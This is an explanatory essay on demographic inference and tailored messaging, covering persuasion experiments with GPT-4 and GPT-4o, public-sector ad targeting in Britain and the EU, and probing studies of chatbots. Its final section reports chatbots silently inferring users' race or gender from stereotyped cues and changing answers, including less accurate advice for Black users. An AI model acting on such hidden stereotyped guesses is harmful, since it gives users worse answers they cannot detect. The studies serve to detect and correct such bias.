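Publishing only group totals protects individuals, but totals that are too broad can hide discrimination. Suppose one employer accepts 30% of Asian applicants and 50% of white ones, while another accepts 70% and 50%. If both employers receive the same number of applicants from each group, the combined acceptance rate is 50% for both groups. The journalist Ryan General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, reports that earlier audits of the hiring platform pymetrics missed racial disparities because they looked at aggregate outcomes. A Stanford-led study found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if Asian candidates had been selected at the rate of the most-selected group for each position. More detailed tables would reveal such gaps, but they would also make people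 easier to identify because the groups are smaller.

The remaining objection is that a company, a government or a thief could use the estimates for something other than detecting discrimination. Deletion and encryption make a finished list much harder to steal, but a company could still make a new one from the names and addresses it holds and the public Census tables. Airbnb's outside partner is some protection against this. Both of LinkedIn's teams work for LinkedIn, which relies on internal rules such as legal approval and minimum group sizes.

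An audit adds little to what a determined company could already infer, but it does make guessing ethnicity routine. Guessing is easiest to defend when the company has tested its method against people's self-reported ethnicity, can't trace the results to individuals, and is bound by rules that it can't quietly change. Under US lending law, regulators may estimate borrowers' race to check a lender's decisions, but the lender may not use those estimates to make those decisions.

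## Does tailoring to a group persuade people, and how do they take it?

An advertiser can use a guess about someone's group to decide what an ad says as well as who sees it. A message tailored to a group, such as young mothers, is usually only slightly more persuasive than a good message sent to everyone. That is the useful comparison because almost any competent message does better than no message. Researchers have tested tailoring mostly with political messages.

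### Matching tested ads to voters

Tailoring can only help if groups respond differently to the same message. Suppose ad A raises support for a policy by 4 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, while ad B raises it by 1 point among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. With equal numbers of each, showing either ad to everyone raises support by 3 points, while showing A to Democrats and B to Republicans raises it by 4.5. If both parties responded best to A, knowing someone's party wouldn't help in choosing between the ads.

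Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. Microtargeting means using personal data to fit messages to individuals or small groups. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they showed over 23,000 people videos about a US immigration bill or universal basic income. They used the answers to have a program work out which video worked best for people with particular traits. They then compared the program's choices, in a new sample of over 5,000 people, with a random video and with the single video that had done best overall.

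Ads matched on one trait, such as party, were 70% more effective than the single best ad. If the best ad raised support by 3 points, the matched ads would raise it by about 5. Matching on further traits, such as age and moral values, did not make the ads more effective.

The advantage also depended heavily on the issue. On immigration, matched ads were more than twice as persuasive as the single best ad, according to a summary of the paper by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. But in a second experiment, where the campaign could raise different issues with different people, matching did no better than showing everyone one well-tested ad.

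The study supports tailoring by one broad trait, provided the campaign can afford to test its ads on thousands of people first. Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a political campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed, whereas a shop can see who bought its product.

Testing is a better way than guessing to find out which ads persuade. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed tests of 617 ads from 51 US campaigns and found it hard to predict which ads would persuade. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that campaign staff, who tend to be young, cosmopolitan and highly political, mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

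### Asking a language model to tailor the message

A language model can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost, but it relies on its own assumptions about what each group finds convincing. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 use people's demographic and political details to write each of them a message on one of four issues. Other participants received an untailored message, or one tailored to traits they didn't have. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, compared with a control group.

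| Issue | Tailored to real traits | Untailored | Tailored to wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the untailored ones, and on China and NATO they did clearly worse. Messages based on nine traits were no more persuasive than messages based on one. Participants aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did, but other traits made no significant difference.

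Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced each group to its most typical opinion and so written stereotypical messages that put readers off. That would fit the evidence that language models exaggerate group differences when they simulate survey respondents, but this experiment didn't test it. Tappin and colleagues may have found a larger benefit because their program learned from people's actual responses to each ad, while GPT-4's messages were based only on its assumptions.

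One widely cited result seems to show that tailoring does persuade people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had basic personal data about its opponents, their odds of moving towards its position were 81.7% higher than those of people who debated a human.

An 81.7% increase in odds is smaller than an 81.7% increase in probability. If 40% of people moved towards a human opponent, 81.7% higher odds would mean that about 55% moved towards GPT-4, not 73%. Because the figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, it also combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of giving it the data. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests that the data helped but doesn't show by how much.

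The largest study isolates the effect of personal data much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. Some models received each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others also used traits such as age, gender and party, either in training or to choose between possible replies.

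| What the researchers changed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training (estimate) | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and personal data added 0.4 points, less than a twentieth of that. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment. But a model without a profile could respond to what people said over an average of seven turns, so the 0.4 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation. The figure might be different for a fixed ad.

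Telling a model to use facts and evidence made its claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

One objection to these results is that averages can hide larger effects on the people a campaign cares about. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) makes this argument and cites a field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but affected some subgroups. The objection is reasonable when it comes to choosing whom to reach, but it is a weaker defence of tailored wording, because Hackenburg and Margetts checked for differences by gender, education, religion and party and found none.

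### What a wrong guess costs

People in these experiments had stated their traits, but a platform often has to guess them. Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages tailored to the wrong traits were only half as persuasive as untailored ones, so tailoring based on wrong guesses can persuade less than not tailoring.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested how wrong guesses about readers affect their donations. In two experiments, about 1,300 Americans each read six short appeals from cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5, and could divide a real ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some fitted a roughly opposite profile. For example, a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might read an appeal meant for an older, right-wing, religious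 man.

In the first experiment, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored appeals raised less. In the second, correctly tailored appeals received an average of 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over generic appeals was about a quarter of a cent. Because all six charities shared the same bonus, some of that gain may have come from donations to the other charities rather than from money people would have kept.

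Readers' ratings of persuasiveness, however, were almost the same in the second experiment for GPT-4.5's correctly tailored and generic appeals (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), and lower for its wrongly tailored ones (4.55). Wrong tailoring made no clear difference to the ratings of appeals written by people. The model may have relied more on the profile it received than the human writers did, though the ratings alone can't show this.

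Whether tailoring pays depends on the precision of the labels. If a correct label adds some persuasion and a wrong one takes some away, then tailoring beats a generic message only when:

precision > loss from a wrong label ÷ (gain from a correct label + loss from a wrong label)

If a correct label gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, at least two thirds of the labels must be right for the gains to offset the losses. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of about 0.4 points, and Hackenburg and Margetts' wrongly tailored messages lost about 3.1 points compared with untailored ones. Together, these figures would raise the required share of correct labels to 88%. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different countries and kinds of message, but the "male" label that data brokers sold in Australia was right 42% of the time, which is below both thresholds.

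A message tailored to the wrong traits can also fail without making readers feel misread. Hackenburg and Margetts asked readers what kind of person would find the message they received most persuasive. The answer "someone very different from me" was only 2.8 percentage points more common among readers whose message was tailored to the wrong traits than among those whose message was tailored correctly. A mismatch is hard to spot in a short text about NATO, but Walter, whose platform has classified him as a young woman, would notice it at once in an ad that began "You're a new mum".

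### When people think targeting is fair

People may object to a label even when it is correct. *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting* (Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia, 2026) reports 14 experiments with 9,399 participants and two tests on Facebook. In one experiment, people looked at an ad for hard seltzer, an alcoholic drink, and read why they were seeing it. Those told the reason was their "gender, age, and/or race" rated the strategy's fairness at 5.67 out of 9, compared with 6.85 among those told the ad was for the general public.

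People also inferred targeting from pictures. They judged a bank's ad less fair when everyone in it was the same race or the same gender. Members of the targeted group reacted similarly. Black participants rated a Toyota campaign on shows and radio stations with a largely Black audience less fair than one on general channels (6.06 against 7.11).

Most of these ratings are still above the middle of the scale, so people saw this targeting as less fair, but not necessarily as unfair. Their judgement was harsher when the researchers stated the basis for targeting directly. In another experiment, 1,388 people rated a company's plan to advertise a new product to one of these audiences:

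| Audience | Fairness (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| People of a particular race | 3.71 |
| People of a particular socioeconomic status | 4.64 |
| People of a particular gender | 4.92 |
| People in a particular region | 5.12 |
| People in a particular age group | 5.17 |
| People who had bought similar products | 5.80 |
| The general public | 5.88 |

Shaddy and colleagues explain these judgements with three conditions. People object less when group membership is some indication of what a person wants, when people have some control over whether they belong, and when the company seems less deliberate in treating groups differently.

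Relevance made a large difference in most of the tests. When a company said without evidence that women preferred its snacks, advertising only to women scored 1.5 points lower for fairness than advertising to everyone. When the company added that 80% of women liked them and only 30% of men did, the gap fell to about 0.3 points. But few real products differ that much in appeal between groups. Even iPhone ownership differed by only about 40 percentage points between rich and poor Americans in 2016.

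People also accepted targeting based on a physical difference. They considered advertising bandages in darker shades to Black customers no less fair than advertising them to everyone. They objected when the bandages instead had patterns that Black customers were supposed to like, though the difference between these two results was only marginally significant.

The researchers tested whether perceived control affects objections to targeting. They used socioeconomic status because people disagree about how much anyone can change it. Participants who thought people had a lot of control over their status objected less to targeting based on it.

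To test the role of intent, they compared a multinational with a small local shop. Advertising only to women lowered the multinational's fairness rating by 1.3 points but the shop's by only 0.5, presumably because the shop couldn't afford to advertise to everyone. Telling people that demographic targeting was standard practice almost eliminated the objection. But these participants were also told that targeting helps ads reach the most interested customers, so relevance may explain part of the result.

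People who make audience profiles may not expect these objections. Shaddy and colleagues surveyed 164 MBA students, as future managers, and found that they did not see demographic targeting as less fair than advertising to everyone.

### From ratings to behaviour

Shaddy and colleagues also measured behaviour. After learning how McDonald's had targeted an ad, participants chose between a $100 McDonald's gift card and a $50 Amazon card, and one participant received the card they chose. Of those told that the ad was for everyone, 31.3% chose the McDonald's card, compared with 24.4% of those told that it was based on demographics.

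On Facebook, the researchers advertised hard seltzer to American women aged 21 to 44. One version said, "You're a woman. So we thought you should be the first to know", and called the drink "for women". The other version left out both mentions of women. The version for women drew about 9 clicks per 1,000 users and the other about 14. In a second test with the same drink, the difference was smaller, with roughly 7 clicks for the women's version and 9 for the other. For a seltzer containing vitamins that people associate with women, both versions drew about 7 clicks, so a plausible reason for addressing women removed the tailored ad's disadvantage but gave it no advantage.

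Facebook's delivery system may have shown the versions to different kinds of women, which makes the first result harder to interpret. Shaddy and colleagues argue that that difference can't easily explain why the penalty appeared for only one of the two drinks.

Both versions went only to women, so these tests measure the effect of announcing the target audience, not of targeting it. An advertiser could conclude that it should keep targeting women without saying so. Naming the group may be particularly risky when the message also evokes a stereotype. Shaddy and colleagues mention BIC's pink pens "For Her" and cite *Calculators for Women* (Kim, Barasz and colleagues, 2023), a study of appeals to identity that alienate customers.

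The favourable rating for behavioural targeting has a similar limitation. Participants read only that a company would advertise to people who had bought similar products. Those people could be almost all men, as with Facebook's lookalike audiences, and participants might have objected to that if they had known.

Ratings of persuasiveness are also a weak guide to what people do. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching political ads to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But it counts people as persuaded if they rated an ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale, which is far less than changing their vote. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people said they would donate more to politicians whose messages matched their ideology. The amount differed by about $2 out of a possible $100 for a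 sizeable gap (one standard deviation) in how liberal they were.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donations. People can also respond to a tactic they know about. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) displayed pop-up warnings alongside political ads matched to viewers' personalities, and the matched ads kept their persuasive advantage.

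An ad may therefore succeed even if people rate its targeting as unfair. Asking about fairness also makes people think about something they might ignore while scrolling. But an experiment lasting a few minutes can't measure how someone feels after months of ads for the wrong age or gender, or whether they eventually leave the platform.

Tailoring to a group is most likely to be worth the risk of a bad reaction when a product meets a need that differs between groups, as with the bandages, or when tests have shown that groups respond differently to a message. If men and women might enjoy a drink equally, labelling it "for women" gains the advertiser little and risks annoying women. Causing offence is a bigger problem for a public health campaign, because the people it offends may be the ones it most needs to reach.

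## What happens when public bodies tailor messages or policy to inferred groups?

A shop can ignore people who don't want what it sells, but a police force or health service has to serve everyone, including people who don't trust it. Targeted advertising is one way to reach them. In an answer to Parliament in February 2026, the British minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said the government was adapting its communications "to meet audiences where they are" (Parallel Parliament, *Government*, 2026). To do this on a platform, officials have to describe the audience using the platform's categories, and those descriptions can easily become stereotypes.

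### British police and government campaigns

In *Influence Policing* (2023), Collier, Stewart and colleagues studied about 12,000 ads from British police forces, government bodies and crime charities. The ads came from the Meta Ad Library, an archive of political and social ads on Facebook and Instagram. Approved researchers can also see which audience each advertiser selected.

Meta doesn't let government advertisers select people by ethnicity or religion. *Patchwork profiling in innovative government communication* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes how some of them therefore combined many interests, places and habits into "patchwork profiles" that resembled the groups they wanted. It also reports that advertisers can select people whose education included "Islamic studies", even though they can't select "Muslim".

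Most police ads used simpler targeting than this. Only 94 of the Metropolitan Police's 472 ads used interests or behaviour, and 42 of West Midlands Police's 191 used interests. The table shows some of the more detailed cases.

| Advertiser and message | Audience selected | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK government: jobs in the intelligence services | Ages 22 to 54, at 25 universities, in small postcode areas with large Black communities | Recruiting a more diverse staff |
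| UK government: a job support scheme | Ages 18 to 24, with interests including afro-textured hair, Hinduism, Pentecostalism and the Pakistan cricket team | Reaching young people from ethnic minorities |
| Greater Manchester Police: an appeal by a murdered man's wife | Ages 18 to 35, in parts of Manchester, with interests including grime music, McDonald's and *Love Island* | Finding witnesses |
| West Midlands Police: a forced marriage helpline | Women aged 16 to 24 in selected postcode areas | Reaching young women from ethnic minorities |
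| A charity: "You can leave the far right" | Ages 16 to 30, in selected towns, interested in online gambling or shooting games but not in feminism or charities | Helping people leave extremist groups |

A guess about ethnicity was used only to decide where to run the intelligence and helpline ads. The job support profile is cruder, because it treats Hindus, Pentecostals and fans of Pakistani cricket as one audience. The archive reports viewers' age, gender and location but not their ethnicity, so it can't show whether any of these ads reached the intended group. It also can't show whether anybody applied for a job or rang the helpline.

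*Influence Policing* (Horgan, Collier and colleagues, 2024), a later paper based on the same archive, describes an ad for a hate crime event in the London borough of Tower Hamlets. The ad used a Facebook category that detected changes in people's activity during Ramadan, which made it a proxy for observant Muslims. The category would miss any Muslim whose use of Facebook didn't change that month.

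Most people targeted by the ad about the far right may have no involvement with it, because involvement is rare. Suppose 1% of young people in a town are involved, and the gambling and gaming profile is three times as common among them as among others. Then only about 3% of the people who fit the profile would be involved, and the other 97% would receive a message implying that they are extremists. The charity also ran ads with the question "Are you worried about your son?" aimed at fathers in selected areas.

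A mistake of this kind matters more when the sender is the police. In 2019, Police Scotland ran a campaign against child sexual abuse, and its Twitter ads targeted men with an interest in pornography. Collier and colleagues point out that a man who knows ads are targeted might conclude that the police suspect him personally.

### Ads for people trying to reach Britain

The researchers most harshly criticise Migrants on the Move, a Home Office campaign to dissuade people in France and Belgium from crossing the Channel in small boats. The ads showed sinking boats, drones and dogs searching lorries, and warned that anyone who helped steer a boat could go to prison as a smuggler.

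The Home Office selected people who had recently been in or were passing through Brussels, Calais and several small towns. It narrowed the audience by language, by whether Facebook classed people as away from home, and by interests such as Syrian cuisine and the Afghan Premier League, a football competition. There were 550 versions of the audience according to the 2023 report, and more than 650 according to Horgan and colleagues. Most versions contained between 100 and 1,000 people.

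Even so, the age and gender of the viewers suggest that many were ordinary residents. Some of the broader ads reached people as far away as Mexico and Jordan. An Arabic speaker who had lived in Brussels for years could see a warning about drowning in the Channel that a French-speaking neighbour would not.

The archive can't show whether the ads stopped anyone from crossing. Collier and colleagues doubt it, and argue that frightening already vulnerable people may make them less willing to seek help from the authorities. That is plausible, but they didn't interview the people who saw the ads. The Home Office ran the ads without a required disclaimer. The public can examine them only because Meta detected that they concerned public policy, removed them and put them in the archive.

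### A broad audience that changed by itself

Police Scotland took a different approach in its 2021 *That Guy* campaign, which urged men to challenge their friends' sexism, with ads aimed at men aged 18 to 35 throughout Scotland. The police chose men because they didn't want to make women responsible for preventing sexual violence. Some ads were placed more narrowly, for example on pornography sites, but the campaign was public and its overall audience was broad.

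The paid ads appeared 4.8 million times and drew about 32,000 clicks. Unpaid posts from the campaign's accounts appeared more than 16 million times, and the website had 80,000 visitors. But women engaged with the campaign more than men did. Politicians and charities had shared it widely, and the researchers think the platforms then showed it to more people like those who were responding. A police communications officer said this had "mucked it up a wee bit".

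*Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier et al., 2024) compares choosing ad categories to writing a prompt for an AI system, because Meta controls ad delivery. When ads reach people outside the intended group, a company may be happy with the unexpected customers, but a police force that wants to change young men's behaviour has paid to reach somebody else. In this case, though, the wider audience also started a national discussion.

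The police team thought it was impossible to measure any change in men's behaviour in the short term. It relied on views, clicks and approving comments, which show that people noticed the message but not that anyone challenged a friend.

### Knife crime messages on chicken boxes

A public body can stereotype an audience without using any platform data. In August 2019, the Home Office began distributing takeaway boxes with the slogan #knifefree to chicken shops in London, Manchester and Birmingham. According to The Week's *Is the chicken shop anti-knife crime campaign racist?*, more than 200 shops signed up for 321,000 boxes. The boxes had true stories inside their lids about young people who had taken up activities such as boxing or music instead of carrying a knife.

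The Labour MP David Lammy said the campaign was "pushing the stereotype that black people love fried chicken" (Thompson, 2019, *Government criticised for ‘racist or stupid’ anti-knife branding in chicken shops*). Dal Babu, a former Metropolitan Police chief superintendent, asked why the Home Office hadn't gone to McDonald's or to fish and chip shops (The Caterer, *Home Office criticised for chicken shop anti-knife crime messages*).

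When the Home Office announced the #KnifeFree chicken boxes, Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, said they would show thousands of young people the consequences of carrying a knife and challenge the idea that a knife makes them safer. *UK's #KnifeFree chicken boxes called offensive and racist by some*, an unsigned news item, attributes the choice of chicken shops to Home Office research, which had found that 67% of their customers were aged 16 to 24 and that young people in focus groups named fast food outlets among their favourite places to meet friends.

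If that figure is right, the shops were a sensible place to find young people, and the department could have chosen them without thinking about race. But the figure doesn't resolve Babu's objection, because other fast food outlets may have had just as many young customers. It also covers only the customers' age, and the share who carry knives is presumably small.

Putting the knife warning only on chicken boxes, rather than on every kind of takeaway box, also made it seem to be partly about people who eat chicken, as well as about knives. Beresford (2019), in *Home Office ‘Knife Free Chicken Box’ Scheme Branded ‘Racist’*, reports that the campaign would also have trained "street teams" talk to people in corner shops, barbers, hair salons and community centres. Unlike the boxes, these teams could respond to what people said.

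The boxes immediately caused a public row. To find out whether they also discouraged anyone from carrying a knife, the Home Office would have needed to compare areas that had the boxes with similar areas that didn't.

### The European Commission's ads on X

From 15 to 28 September 2023, the European Commission ran ads on X to win support for its proposed law on child sexual abuse. Critics call the proposal "chat control" because they believe it would let authorities read encrypted messages.

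The privacy organisation noyb says the Commission wanted to change opinion in the Netherlands to win the country's support for the proposal. The Commission excluded users from seeing the ads if they were linked to keywords that included "Alternative für Deutschland", "Vox", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian". The first two are right-wing parties in Germany and Spain, and Meloni is Italy's prime minister. noyb concludes that the Commission used the keywords as proxies for political views, in order to reach only liberal or left-wing users.

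noyb complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The complaint concerned both political views and religious beliefs, according to Euronews (2023). On 13 December 2024, the EDPS decided that the Commission had unlawfully processed the complainant's personal data, including special category data, which EU law protects more strictly. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024) reports that the Commission received a reprimand. noyb's own record, *C073-01 European Commission*, lists the case as "partly won".

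The Commission used keywords as a proxy for political views instead of asking users how they voted. A user interested in Meloni may be a supporter, an opponent or a journalist, so the keywords must have misclassified some users. The decision still treated the campaign as involving data on political views, so an institution can't escape responsibility by using a proxy.

The decision was about data use and doesn't show whether the ads changed anyone's mind. Even if the data use had been lawful, there would still be a democratic objection, because the Commission was promoting its own bill and the exclusions kept its arguments away from some of the people most likely to dispute them. Horgan and colleagues make the same point about British police ads, which can be hidden from the groups most likely to scrutinise them. They found no formal way to hold the police to account for such campaigns, because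 officials regard them as "just communications".

Collier and colleagues recommend a public register of police campaigns that shows how they were targeted. Open Rights Group (2025), a British campaigning organisation, wants Meta to publish every category an advertiser selected for each ad. Either measure would let people outside the audience see whom a public body had tried to reach or avoid.

### When tailoring reaches people others miss

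The case for tailoring is strongest when a group lacks access to something it needs. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Ronald Victor and colleagues, 2018) recruited 319 Black men with high blood pressure who were regular customers of 52 barbershops in the Los Angeles area. Barbershops were also one of the settings the #knifefree teams visited.

The researchers randomly assigned the shops to two groups. In one, barbers encouraged the men to meet pharmacists, who came to the shop and could prescribe medication. In the other, barbers encouraged them to see a doctor and live more healthily. After six months, systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen by an average of 27 points among men offered the pharmacists and 9 points among the others.

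The difference between 27 and 9 comes from bringing treatment to the shop, not from using a familiar messenger, because men in both groups heard about their health from a barber they knew. The programme also didn't depend on inferring anything about an individual. The researchers used a fact about the group only to decide where to go, and they measured each man's blood pressure before he took part.

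The Scottish Violence Reduction Unit's *You Decide* campaign also used location to provide a service. Support workers normally met victims of serious violence in hospital and could refer them to help with housing, addiction or mental health. When the pandemic kept the workers out, the unit advertised similar help in deprived areas and around hospitals, with voice-overs in local accents. It used public deprivation statistics and no police records, and repeat victims of violence helped design the ads.

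Both programmes adapted access or language, whereas the chicken boxes and the far-right ads relied on assumptions about a group's tastes or faults. One way to tell these two kinds of tailoring apart is by the effect of a wrong guess. Someone can ignore an ad for a helpline they don't need, but a father whose son has no interest in politics may reasonably resent being asked whether the boy is an extremist.

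Translating a campaign doesn't make it benign, since the Home Office also translated its threats about crossing the Channel. Translation helps most when people can choose the language themselves. If a benefits office guesses that someone reads Polish, it can offer a Polish form next to the English one, so a wrong guess does almost no harm.

Public bodies can sometimes target messages by what people do, without guessing at a group. The Scottish Centre for Crime and Justice Research (SCCJR) describes Google ads that warned teenagers who searched for illegal online services. Civil Service World's *Study finds government using personal data to target messages* mentions a government training podcast which claimed that the Home Office had sent fire safety tips to the smart speakers of people who had bought candles. Buying candles is relevant to fire risk whatever the buyer's age or ethnicity. Many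 people would still be unnerved to learn that the government was using their purchases to choose messages for their smart speakers.

### Why interests are poor evidence of needs

Officials can also use engagement data to decide which services to provide. This is riskier than using it to place an ad, because a wrong conclusion can affect people who never use the platform.

Suppose a council wants to know what its 10,000 residents over 65 need, and 6,000 of them belong to a local online forum. Among these older residents, 20% of forum members and 50% of non-members need help getting to medical appointments. In total, 3,200 of them need this help, or 32%. Data from the forum alone would put the figure at 20%, even if it recorded every member's needs perfectly.

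The forum may not represent its own members either. Say 300 of the 6,000 write 20 comments a month each, and 60% of those comments are about parking. The other 5,700 write one comment every two months on average, and 10% of theirs are about parking. Parking then accounts for 44% of all comments, although the average member devotes only 12.5% of their comments to it. A council that counted comments would mostly be hearing from one member in twenty. Even a count that corrected for this would show what members discuss, not what they want the council to do.

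Policy based on a group average can exclude people even when the average is accurate and the data cover everyone. If 70% of a council's 10,000 older residents are happy to book appointments online, closing the telephone line may shut out the other 3,000. Wrong labels add further errors. If Walter were mislabelled as a young mother, his diaper search and nursery rhymes would count as evidence of what young mothers need, and his own needs would be missing from the figures for men in their sixties.

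A survey of randomly chosen residents avoids the first two problems because it includes people who are offline and counts each person once. With 1,000 answers, the council could expect to estimate the 32% figure to within about three percentage points, assuming that people who reply resemble people who don't. That assumption is often untrue, and a survey can only measure the needs it asks about.

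Consultation lets residents raise those other needs and explain why a service doesn't work for them. But people choose to attend meetings, much as the forum's most active members choose to post, so the council shouldn't treat the number of complaints as a measure of public opinion. Platform data are faster and cheaper than either method. If comments about buses suddenly increase, the council could reasonably ask residents about buses, but shouldn't change the timetable on that basis.

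### Counting migrants with an advertising tool

Platform data are more useful to policymakers when they are used to estimate how many people are in a place, and when other records can correct the estimate. Meta estimates how many users fit an advertiser's chosen audience before the advertiser pays. A researcher can request this estimate for people who used to live in a particular country, and repeat the request every few weeks, without seeing any individual's data.

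*The Impact of Hurricane Maria on Out-migration from Puerto Rico* (Monica Alexander, Kivan Polimis and Emilio Zagheni, 2019) used Facebook's audience counts to estimate migration after the hurricane struck in September 2017, when official statistics were still many months away. The counts indicated that the number of Puerto Rican migrants in the mainland United States rose by about 17% between October 2017 and January 2018, and suggested that some people went back in the following months. An early estimate like this can help a state plan school places and housing.

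The raw counts are too low because not every migrant uses Facebook or is recognised as one, so researchers compare them with a survey:

estimated migrants = audience count now × (survey estimate then ÷ audience count then)

If a survey found 50,000 migrants in a region when the platform counted 30,000, applying the same ratio to a later platform count of 36,000 gives an estimate of 60,000. This only works if the platform still identifies the same share of migrants. If that share had risen from 60% to 72%, the true number would still be 50,000, and the apparent growth would come entirely from the platform identifying more of them. Alexander and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing the trend for Puerto Ricans with trends for other migrant groups, which a general change in Facebook's methods should also have affected.

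The method requires no information about what Puerto Ricans like or believe, and errors about individuals matter little as long as the total can be corrected. But an advertiser can also send messages to the people in such an audience. The Home Office used similar categories, including language and recent travel, to aim some of its Channel ads at groups of fewer than 1,000 people.

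## What happens when a chatbot or an age check acts on its guess?

People can usually ignore an ad meant for somebody else. But if a chatbot guesses wrong, it may give them a worse answer, and a wrong guess by an age check makes them lose access to part of a service. The chatbot's mistake is harder to notice because users don't see what it would have told someone else.

### How a chatbot estimates who is speaking

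A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its next word from them. Men and women write somewhat differently on average, so activations that reflect the difference help the model predict text, even though nobody programs it to record the user's gender or age. Researchers can look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one attribute from the activations.

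In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read an open chatbot model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed the estimates on a dashboard beside the chat and let people change them. Participants in a user study liked the dashboard and became more aware of biased behaviour. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) report in *Reading Between the Prompts* that the project also produced evidence that the model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it classified as men.

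Chen's team had trained its probes on conversations written by a language model. These conversations mostly conveyed a user's group through stereotypes, which made it impossible to isolate the stereotypes' effect. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore built 14,000 conversations from templates. A simulated user said hello, with or without stating their group, and then sent six messages about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some messages mentioned neutral items, such as bread, and others items stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

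When users mentioned stereotypically Asian items without stating their race, the probe read "Asian" from the model Gemma 2 9B in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so asking a chatbot what it has inferred is a poor way to find out. When one of these users asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

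Stating a group helped, but it did not always prevent a wrong guess. When users gave their gender and then discussed topics associated with another gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama up to 38.6% of the time. If Walter told such a chatbot that he is a man and then asked a few questions about knitting, it might still infer that he is a woman.

The researchers could correct this by pushing the model's activations towards the stated group. They had less success with users who had not stated a group. Pushing the model towards "no information" generally made its stories and advice mention the stereotyped group more often.

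Neplenbroek and colleagues did not measure whether stereotyped users got worse answers, but they cite earlier work on this. One finding was that chatbots' college and neighbourhood recommendations were less accurate for Black users than for white users when compared with where people actually study and live.

### Does the estimate change the answer?

A probe can show that information about the user is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for that link in five small open models. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, of which only one contained cues to a group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. Both ended with a request for five films. The researchers compared the recommendations and measured how far the cues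 had moved the activations:

signal = size of (activations with cues − activations without cues) ÷ size of activations for the request alone

The recommendations changed significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and cue. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed them in all five models. Cues suggesting a white user changed them in none, plausibly because the models' default recommendations already resemble what they would give a white user.

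For the Black and child cues, larger signals were associated with larger changes in the films, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.85. Yan and colleagues then removed the relevant part of the activations in three of the models while the models were answering. This could suppress the cue's influence, which is much better evidence that the signal helps cause the change. Removing the activations worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But only for some models and attributes could the method remove one attribute's influence without affecting another's.

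Recommending children's films to a child does little harm, so changing an answer to suit the user isn't always a fault. Suppose Walter has told a chatbot that he is 61. If he asks which vaccines he is due, the chatbot should consider his age because the correct answer depends on it. If he asks which laptop to buy for editing video, his age is irrelevant, and steering him towards a simple machine with large keys would be stereotyping. Age should change the chatbot's answer only if a well-informed person who was certain of it would change their advice. When the age is only a guess, even the vaccine answer is risky, because a chatbot that took Walter for a young mother would give him the wrong list.

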